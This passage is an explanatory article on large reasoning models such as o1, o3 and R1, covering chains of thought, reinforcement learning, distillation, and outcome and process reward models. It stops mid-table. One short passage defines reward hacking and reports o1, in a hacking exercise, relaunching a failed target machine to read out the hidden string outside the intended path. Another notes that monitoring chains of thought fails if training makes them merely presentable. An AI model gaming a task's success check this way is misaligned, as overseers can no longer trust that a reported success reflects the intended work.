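# Large reasoning models: reasoning data, process and outcome rewards, and test-time compute

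## What o1 and o3 are, and what was disclosed about them

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, followed by the full o1 that December and o3 in April 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released a comparable model called R1 in January 2025. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek described the training and let anyone download the model. These models did several times better on competition mathematics than the ordinary chat models of the day, and they also made large gains in programming and science. Several things had changed at once, and OpenAI has said little about which of them produced the gains.

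### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y to a question x is therefore a product of many small predictions:

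P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A language model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If it has to start its reply with the answer, it can use only a small, fixed amount of computation on the problem, however hard the problem is. A chain of thought lets it run many more times before it answers, and each intermediate result becomes part of the input for what follows.

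In OpenAI's public talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (October 2024), Giambattista Parascandolo, who worked on o1, showed an early example of a chain of thought. In 2021 he had asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sells if it sells 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When told to think about it first, the same model, without retraining, worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and arrived at the correct total of 322. The chain of thought is therefore older than o1, and OpenAI added training aimed at producing good ones.

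That training comes in three broad kinds. Pretraining shows the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters to make each actual next token more probable. The result is called a base model. In Understanding AI's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of thinking*, Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, describes base models as mostly autocomplete. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but uses a much smaller set of example solutions, which the model learns to imitate. If a stronger model wrote those solutions, this is called distillation.

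Reinforcement learning supplies no solutions to imitate. The model under training, which the field calls the policy and writes as π, samples its own responses; a reward r scores them; and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The aim is to maximize the average reward, and the direction of the update is

E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π itself.

Supervised fine-tuning also pushes along ∇ log π(y | x), but somebody else wrote y, and every example counts in full. In reinforcement learning, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a policy that never produces a correct answer has a gradient of zero and learns nothing. The base model therefore has to be fairly good already. Noam Brown, another o1 researcher, made a similar point in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, where he said he thought the same approach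 on top of GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, and it is a verifiable reward if a program can compute it, for instance by matching an answer or running tests on code. Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward without getting better at the task the reward stands for. The October talk included an example close to reward hacking. OpenAI had given o1 a hacking exercise that counted as solved if the model retrieved a hidden string from another machine, but that machine had failed to start. The model found a way to launch a new copy of the machine and read out the string without breaking in.

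### Four ways to count a correct answer

Language models are random, so "how often is it right?" has more than one answer. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. If the samples are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, ten samples contain a correct answer 65% of the time, and 64 samples do 99.9% of the time. The formula applies to a single problem, not to the average over a test. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half stays at 50% however many samples it draws. Even when one of the samples is correct, it still has to be picked out from the rest.

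Majority vote, which OpenAI calls consensus, returns the most common final answer among the sampled solutions. It needs no checker, but it works only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one a scorer ranks highest, so its results depend on how good the scorer is. Both methods, like a longer chain of thought, use test-time compute, which is computation on a question after training is over.

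### The September 2024 results

The showpiece in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, was the AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American high school students on which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2024 exams GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard chat model at the time, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one sample per problem, 83% by majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. The appendix to the post gives finer figures, in percent:

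| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one sample | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science), one sample | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MATH (competition problems), one sample | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge), one sample | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

(OpenAI did not explain why GPT-4o has 12% in the text and 9.3% in the appendix.)

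In the second row, voting over 64 samples from GPT-4o raised its score by only about four points. A single sample from o1 scored about sixty points higher than GPT-4o did with voting. Whatever OpenAI did, it changed the individual chains, and voting over more of GPT-4o's chains would not have been a substitute. The 93% score, by contrast, required a thousand responses per problem and a scorer that OpenAI has never described.

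The gains were also uneven, large in mathematics and physics and small on MMLU. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. Two explanations fit these results. One is that o1 was trained on problems with checkable answers. Brown gave the other in Sequoia Capital's interview with three of the o1 researchers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He said that extra time helps with problems that are much easier to check than to solve, such as a Sudoku, but not with questions like naming the capital of Bhutan.

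### The two curves

The announcement also carried two scatter plots, which have probably had more influence than any of the scores. Both show o1's pass@1 on the AIME. One plots it against training compute, meaning the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other against test-time compute. In each, the points climb along a nearly straight line. But the compute axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means

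accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(compute),

and every tenfold increase in compute buys the same b percentage points. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* gives the less flattering description of the same plots: the cost rises exponentially while accuracy rises in a line.

OpenAI put no units or numbers on the compute axes, so outsiders cannot tell from them how many tokens or chip-hours a given point represents. But Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), found that each axis spans almost exactly a factor of 100, and a later version of the figure with relative multiples printed on it confirms this. Over that range, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% with test-time compute and from about 33% to 66% with training compute. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, which means that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.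 His readings strictly imply a figure closer to 4,000, but 10,000 is roughly consistent with another OpenAI chart, in which accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as training compute increases 10,000-fold across o1 and then o3.

Neither curve is as clean an experiment as it looks. OpenAI did not say how it varied test-time compute. Lambert pointed out, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), that one could get such a plot without controlling length, by sampling many answers and grouping them by the number of tokens used. OpenAI also did not give the length of the chains at each point on the training curve. If they grew longer during training, some of the apparent effect of training is due to longer answers. The plots show that both training and test-time compute matter, but not how much each contributes.

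### What OpenAI said about the method, and what it kept back

In a short official description, OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm teaches the model "how to think productively using its ...", and needs little data to do so. Through this training, it wrote, o1 learns to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that isn't working. In the October talk, Parascandolo said one motive was that people rarely write down their inner monologue, so there is little of it to imitate. His colleague Hongyu Ren said that for the smaller o1-mini, OpenAI gave reasoning data more weight in pretraining and then ran the same high-compute reinforcement learning.

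Only one statement compares two possible causes. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, OpenAI recalls that the obvious plan was to train on thought processes that people wrote out, and that reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought worked even better. OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the exact reward, the training problems, the model's size, the compute, or whether the model imitated any worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. It also hid the raw chains of thought. Users saw a summary that the model wrote, and the announcement included a handful of full examples. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage, and a wish to monitor the chains for things like signs of manipulation. Such monitoring would not work if training had taught the model to keep the chains presentable. Brown compared hiding the chains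 to not sharing a model's weights.

### The early guesses

This gap prompted a good deal of speculation, which the computer scientist Sasha Rush sorted into four "suspects" in a lecture. The simplest was guess and check, which means sampling solutions, keeping the ones with right answers, and training on those. The second was process rewards, where a process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only its end. The third was tree search like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which explores many branching continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The fourth was learning to correct, where the model trains on chains that contain an error and then its repair.

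In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Lambert first guessed that o1 combined process rewards with search. He thought OpenAI had trained o1 with step-level scores, and that when answering, the model generated several candidates for each step and kept the best. This was a sensible guess because the price was high for a model that seemed no bigger than GPT-4o, the test-time curve suggested that the compute used per answer could be adjusted, and the published chains of thought backtracked. It also fit OpenAI's earlier work, which had found in 2023 that supervising each step beat supervising only the outcome on competition mathematics. Hunter Lightman, who led that work, was on the o1 team. As late as December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning*, an academic roadmap for reproducing o1, still gave search an important role in both training and testing.

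OpenAI's researchers repeatedly suggested that the design was simpler. At a question session for developers, one of them called o1 a "model" and "not a system". Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had long discussed how to get a model to backtrack and correct itself, and then, as a baseline, tried just letting it think for longer. The model began to do both more or less on its own. Lightman had doubted he would ever see a next-token predictor backtrack. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December, its researcher Nat McAleese described the series as "just" language models with reinforcement learning on top, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

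By then Lambert had changed his mind and was arguing for outcome rewards and one long chain. Part of his evidence came from his own work. When his team trained an open model, Tulu 3, on verifiable rewards for longer than was useful, it began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that".

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark on which o3 had just scored up to 87%, speculated that o3 searched over chains of thought much as AlphaZero searches over moves. The cost of the test seemed to support him, but it can be explained without search. At o1's prices, roughly $5,000 a puzzle would buy about 80 million tokens, far more than one chain could hold, but the test used 1,024 separate samples per puzzle. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) divides the total of 5.7 billion tokens by 100 puzzles and 1,024 samples to get about 55,000 tokens per sample, a plausible length for a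 single ordinary chain.

If taken at face value, these remarks make it unlikely that o1 and o3 use tree search when answering. They are less informative about training. Reinforcement learning can include rewards for individual steps, and Lambert still thought OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples, or had a model inspect the chains that ended in a wrong answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero later showed that reinforcement learning on outcomes alone can work, but this doesn't show that OpenAI used that method.

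### o3 and after

OpenAI previewed o3 on December 20, 2024, skipping the name "o2" because of a trademark, and released it on April 16, 2025. The preview version solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the best earlier models had solved about 2%. McAleese credited the improvement over o1 to more reinforcement learning. In its release post, OpenAI (2025) reported an additional order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", and said it had also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools such as web search and Python. Lambert suspected that o3 also had a larger base model. Because several things changed at once, comparing o1 with o3 can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

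By late 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT, and long chains of thought were no longer limited to a separate line of models. The general-purpose models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the leading Chinese laboratories routinely had reasoning modes, often with a setting for how much reasoning to do.

Based on what has been disclosed, four things could explain the performance of o1 and o3: training on good worked solutions, reward models that grade each step, reinforcement learning on whether the final answer is right, and more computation when answering. OpenAI emphasizes the last two. It has not published an experiment that varies one of the four while holding the others fixed, so most of the evidence about their effects comes from open models.

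## Training on worked solutions

Imitating worked solutions is the simplest of the four candidates. Each example usually consists of a question, a reasoning trace and a final answer, as in *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a dataset built from R1's output.

For a question x and a solution y, the imitation loss is

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

and training lowers its average over all the examples. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, while one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore has most effect where the example departs from what the model would have written. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the solution is correct, so everything rests on how somebody chose y.

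### Where the solutions come from

People have written many solutions, but they write them for other people and leave out the dead ends. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), argues that human solutions often lack the reflection and checking that a model would need to learn.

Training on short solutions can even lower a model's scores. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on short solutions from a public collection of competition problems. Its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH test, fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. When they instead used about 4,600 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, the score rose to 89.2%. On the 2024 AIME, the model's score fell from 16.7% to 13.3% with the short solutions and rose to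 40% with the long traces.

A model can also write its own training examples. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the solutions with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when trained this way. It scored 60% when trained to answer directly, and a model 30 times larger scored 73%.

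Sampling and filtering of this kind, the "guess and check" of the early theories about o1, usually goes by the name of rejection sampling.

### One round of rejection sampling

Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems and samples eight solutions to each from a model. The model solves 400 easy problems 80% of the time, 400 medium ones 20% of the time, and 200 hard ones never. On average, this yields 2,560 correct solutions to the easy problems, 640 to the medium ones and none to the hard ones. The developer fine-tunes on these 3,200 correct solutions and discards the other 4,800.

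Four fifths of that training set covers problems the model could already mostly solve. Keeping at most one correct solution per problem gives a better balance. A medium problem has at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so about 333 medium problems remain and make up 45% of the smaller set. If fine-tuning then raises the success rate on medium problems to, say, 50%, the next round starts from that rate. The 200 hard problems contribute nothing to either training set.

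Zelikman and colleagues ran into this limit when their loop stopped improving once the model solved no new problems. To get past it, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked it for reasoning that leads to that answer, and removed the hint before training. This method, which they called rationalization, adds hard problems to the training set, but the model may learn from justifications it made up to fit the answer.

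The STaR paper also notes that its method is close to reinforcement learning. With a right-or-wrong reward, the reinforcement learning update is the gradient for imitating the correct samples. STaR approximates this update, but takes many training steps on one batch of samples before drawing new ones. Some of the gain attributed to good data therefore comes from checking answers.

Checking only the final answer lets through solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning, though this seems to matter less than one might expect. For *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), people picked out the solutions with sound reasoning from those a stronger model wrote for multiple-choice questions about dates. Student models trained on every solution with the right answer did 5–11% better than those trained only on the hand-picked ones. The paper explains this as a trade-off between the quality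 of the examples and their number.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

A stronger model can supply solutions to problems that the student model never solves. DeepSeek sampled several solutions per question from a partly trained R1, kept the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then fine-tuned smaller open models on the whole set, without reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9% of the 2024 AIME, three times GPT-4o's score.

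DeepSeek also tried the alternative, running reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps with mathematics, code and science problems. The scores below are in percent, for one sample per problem:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
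| R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

(LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.)

For someone who wants a good 32B model and can download R1, this comparison is reason enough to choose distillation. It is much weaker evidence about what causes reasoning ability. The traces exist because DeepSeek had already run reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion parameters, and the comparison leaves out that compute. The student also scored below its teacher on every test. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that distillation is economical, but that going further may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

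Distillation may also have less of an advantage when data is scarce. *LIMR* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on 1,389 well-chosen problems matched or beat training on all 8,523, and compared well with supervised fine-tuning for smaller models.

### Cold-start data in R1

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. R1-Zero scored well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore trained the base model to imitate a few thousand long reasoning traces, called cold-start data, before starting reinforcement learning.

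Most of the raw material came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more along the same lines, and people checked the output. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores after each stage:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval (following instructions) |
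|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| First reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| Second reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

After the cold start, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on the AIME, and reinforcement learning recovered most of the difference. This fits the stated motive of mainly making the product more pleasant to use. The cold-started model's 59% was still far above the 15.6% at which R1-Zero began training, so a few thousand traces taught the base model a great deal. Those traces had come out of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek didn't report a run of the full pipeline without the cold start, so the cold start's effect on the final scores is unknown.

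In other settings, a warm-up is closer to a necessity. A model that has never seen a tool's format is unlikely to produce it by chance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that needed supervised fine-tuning first because its output was too badly formed to be graded during reinforcement learning.

### What a model picks up from a trace

Long traces contain facts, calculations, stock phrases like "wait", and a certain order of steps. To find out which of these matter, Li and colleagues damaged the 4,618 correct QwQ traces in different ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

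| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All phrases like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| One third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All thinking steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |
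| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Training on traces that end in a wrong answer gave most of the benefit of training on correct ones, but shuffling the steps removed all of the benefit. Models trained on shuffled traces wrote long responses full of reflective phrases, and more than 92% of those responses opened with a phrase like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Length and the vocabulary of self-correction are therefore not enough, because the steps also have to follow from one another.

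The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", goes too far. The model was useless when every digit in its training traces was randomized. When a third of the steps were shuffled, it scored about as well as it did with the milder kinds of damage to content, so the contrast between structure and content depends partly on the amount of damage. A trace with a wrong final answer may also consist mostly of sound steps. A safer reading is that this kind of fine-tuning teaches a way of proceeding, which the student can learn despite many errors in the examples.

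Fine-tuning on long worked solutions also makes the model write longer answers. On AIME problems, the original model wrote 825 tokens on average, and after fine-tuning on the correct long traces it wrote 15,902. A gain from the training data is therefore also a gain from test-time compute, and Li and colleagues did not hold length fixed to separate the two.

### A thousand examples

Early in 2025 two groups claimed that about a thousand examples were enough. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Thinking model write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that Qwen2.5's 7B or 32B chat model could solve. From the remaining 24,496 they drew 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and raised its AIME score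 from 26.7% to 50%. (A trick for making the model think longer added another 6.7 points.)

They then trained on other selections from the same pool:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random, after the quality filter | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

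Selecting the 1,000 longest traces raised the GPQA score to 59.6% but lowered the MATH-500 score to 90.4%. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that quality, difficulty and diversity all matter, and that the other 58,000 examples add little.

These results are noisier than they look because the AIME test has only 30 problems. The chosen set beat the random one by four problems, and the full pool beat the chosen set by one. The 95% interval for that last difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full pool. Even before this training, Li and colleagues measured the Qwen model at 16.7% on the same exam and Muennighoff and colleagues measured it at 26.7%, a gap of three problems. Correctness does not explain the chosen set's quality, since an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of its solutions correct.

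In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected more strictly for difficulty. From tens of millions of problems, they first dropped those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those on which R1 and other strong reasoning models often failed. This left 817. Their model scored 57.1% on the AIME and 94.8% on MATH, while earlier models fine-tuned on about 100 times as much data had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. But the datasets differed in the kind of solution as well as in size. The one they highlight for comparison is the collection of short solutions that made Qwen worse in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the kind of solution may explain more of the gap than the number.

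### Teachers and filters in OpenThoughts

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments for *OpenThoughts*, the most thorough public study of worked solutions as training data. In each experiment, they changed one step of the data recipe, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

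QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scores 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Students that learned from QwQ-32B's traces outscored R1's students by 1.9 points when trained on code questions and by 2.6 points when trained on mathematics questions. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 11 to 13 points lower than R1's. The experiments don't explain why QwQ-32B was the better teacher, but the model comes from the same family as the student, so its traces may be easier for the student to imitate.

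Filtering out bad answers didn't help either. For mathematics, using GPT to filter the solutions gave an average of 40.0%, while discarding the same number at random gave 41.6%. This agrees with the results of training on corrupted traces and on s1's data, which included many wrong solutions. It may not hold for rejection sampling from a weak model, because there the filter supplies most of the information about what a good solution is.

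The choice of questions mattered much more. The best and worst sources of code questions were 17 points apart, and two good sources beat a mixture of sixteen by about 5 points. Picking questions that a language model rated as difficult, or answered at length, added 4 to 6 points over random choice. With good questions, Guha and colleagues could sample 16 solutions to each and lose little by having fewer distinct questions.

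The final OpenThoughts dataset has 1.2 million examples. The 7B model trained on it solved 53% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

### Do a few good examples suffice?

A few examples are enough to greatly improve a model that is already strong, but not enough for the best results. Muennighoff and colleagues list AIME scores for 32B models based on Qwen2.5: 26.7% with no reasoning examples, 50% with their own 1,000, 63.3% with 17,000 traces from R1, and 72.6% with DeepSeek's 800,000. The first thousand examples account for about half of the total gain, though the comparison is rough because the teachers and recipes differ. The smaller OpenThoughts models needed far more examples. An early 7B version trained on 17,000 scored 14.3% on the 2024 AIME, and the final one, trained on 1.2 million, scored 69%, though the recipe had also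 improved.

Both small-data papers have the same explanation for their success. Pretraining had already supplied the mathematics, and the examples only showed the model how to use it. Several findings support this:

- Li and colleagues got similar scores when they updated fewer than 5% of the parameters, which would be surprising if the model were absorbing much new knowledge.
- They also found that fine-tuning helped most where the original model could already find correct answers by repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts each, and 17,000 long traces barely improved it.
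- The pretraining data of the time was no longer innocent of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* says that its base model saw a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

Developers also often add a stage called mid-training, late in pretraining, that gives extra weight to mathematics, code and worked solutions. A thousand examples added after these stages are a small part of the model's total training data. Even DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain its base model.

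The other hidden requirement is a teacher model that can already reason. R1's traces come from a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and s1's come from a reasoning model that Google had already built. These experiments therefore show that long reasoning can be copied into a capable model with little training, but not that anyone could have produced the first such model from a thousand examples.

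### Where imitation stops helping

*What Broke & Why* argues that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best match the demonstrator. This is too strict as a general rule, because STaR's model improved by training on solutions it had written itself. But the extra information came from the answer key, and copying alone doesn't provide that information.

Another problem is that the student learns to predict each token from the teacher's preceding text, but once trained it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026) lists this mismatch, called exposure bias, among the known weaknesses of copying traces, along with memorization and sensitivity to data quality.

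Imitation can also damage a model that already reasons well. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on medical questions with answers but no reasoning. The model's responses became shorter and less accurate, since the loss penalizes a long chain of reasoning when the example has none. According to *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026), direct fine-tuning even on expert solutions severely worsens the reasoning of models that have been through reinforcement learning. In the paper's method, the model being trained writes reasoning traces together with a frozen copy of itself, so that the training text stays close to what it would naturally produce. With this method, fewer than 1,000 human solutions brought significant gains. This suggests that the problem with human solutions is partly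 their form, which a model can translate.

On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias by having the student write its own solutions and training it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares this with reinforcement learning on several reasoning tests. The distilled students improved quickly, then leveled off or got worse, especially when teacher and student came from different model families. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved more slowly but kept improving. The paper uses this comparison to motivate a hybrid method, in which the teacher guides the student token by token only on responses that earn a good reward.

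## Reward models that grade answers and reward models that grade steps

Rejection sampling uses an answer key to decide which solutions to keep. New questions have no answer key, so developers train a language model, called a reward model, to score a solution using only the text of the question and the solution. They can use the score to pick the best of N samples or as the reward in reinforcement learning. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from a label for every step.

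### Outcome reward models

An ORM's training example consists of a question x, a solution with steps s₁ to sₙ, and a label c, which is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The model outputs a score p between 0 and 1, and training lowers

L = −[ c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p) ].

A score of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss if the answer is right and 2.3 if it is wrong. The labels are easy to get because a program can produce them. But a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is also labeled 1.

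Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, showed how much such a model, which they called a verifier, can help. OpenAI commissioned GSM8K for this work, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems for only two passes, because its samples became too alike after that. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained the verifier to predict the labels. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the top one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

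Their verifier made a prediction after every token, always with the whole solution's label as the target. This worked better in the end than one prediction after the last token, and it overfit less. (They used squared error for the loss, and found that the logarithmic version made almost no difference.)

Accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores above the correct ones. If one sample in a thousand is like this, a pool of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a pool of 3,200 has a 96% chance.

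### Process reward models

A PRM's training example has a label zₜ for each step, equal to 1 if the step is correct. After reading the question and the steps up to t, the model outputs a score pₜ. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write the usual loss as

L = −(1/m) Σₜ [ zₜ · log pₜ + (1 − zₜ) · log(1 − pₜ) ], for t = 1 to m,

where m is the first incorrect step, or the last step if there are no errors. Training ignores everything after the first error.

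An ORM that predicts at every token also scores partial solutions, but those scores estimate the chance that the final answer will be right, while a PRM's scores estimate whether the work so far is sound. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, a correct but routine first step should get about 0.05 from an ORM and nearly 1 from a PRM.

Reinforcement learning can also reward individual steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines a step-level reward as one given at the end of each step. With only an outcome reward, the training algorithm has to infer which steps helped or hurt the result, a problem known as credit assignment.

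### Turning step scores into one score

To rank whole solutions, a PRM's step scores have to become a single number. The three common choices are the product of the scores, the lowest score, and the score of the last step:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Twenty-one steps at 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

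If pₜ is the probability that step t is correct given that the earlier steps are, then multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. But the product also penalizes length. In the table, a solution with 21 good steps ranks just below one with three steps, the last of which is probably wrong. This penalty would be reasonable if a score of 0.95 meant a 5% chance of error, since long solutions have more places to go wrong, but it is an artifact if the PRM never scores even obviously correct steps above 0.95.

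In practice the choice has mattered little for PRMs trained on human labels. In the largest such study, described below, scoring solutions by the product of their step scores solved 78.2% of the test problems, and scoring them by the minimum solved 77.6%. According to Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the last step's score works better when the training labels are machine-made estimates of the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Such estimates overlap from step to step, so multiplying them makes no sense, and the last one already takes the whole solution into account.

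### Right answers and right reasoning on GSM8K

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways and measured two error rates. The first was the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The second, trace error, was the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step. For example, one solution correctly concluded that a man who uses six face masks a day uses 12 in two days, but only after stating that there are "2 days in a day".

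Uesato and colleagues' "process-based" methods included imitating GSM8K's human solutions as well as training on step labels. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions written by the model, which gave 9,856 step labels. Because this was so little data, the researchers started the PRM from the parameters of an ORM already trained on 96 samples per problem.

Their reinforcement learning worked by repeated selection and imitation, in three versions:

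- With final-answer rewards, the model imitated its own samples that had correct answers, as in STaR.
- With ORM rewards, it imitated the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions.
- With PRM rewards, it wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there. It then imitated the finished solution.

Some runs began with a model fine-tuned on human solutions, and others with the base model and five worked examples in its prompt. At test time, every model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one. (The reward model's choice was a weighted vote, in which each solution counted in proportion to its score.) The error rates are in percent:

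| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
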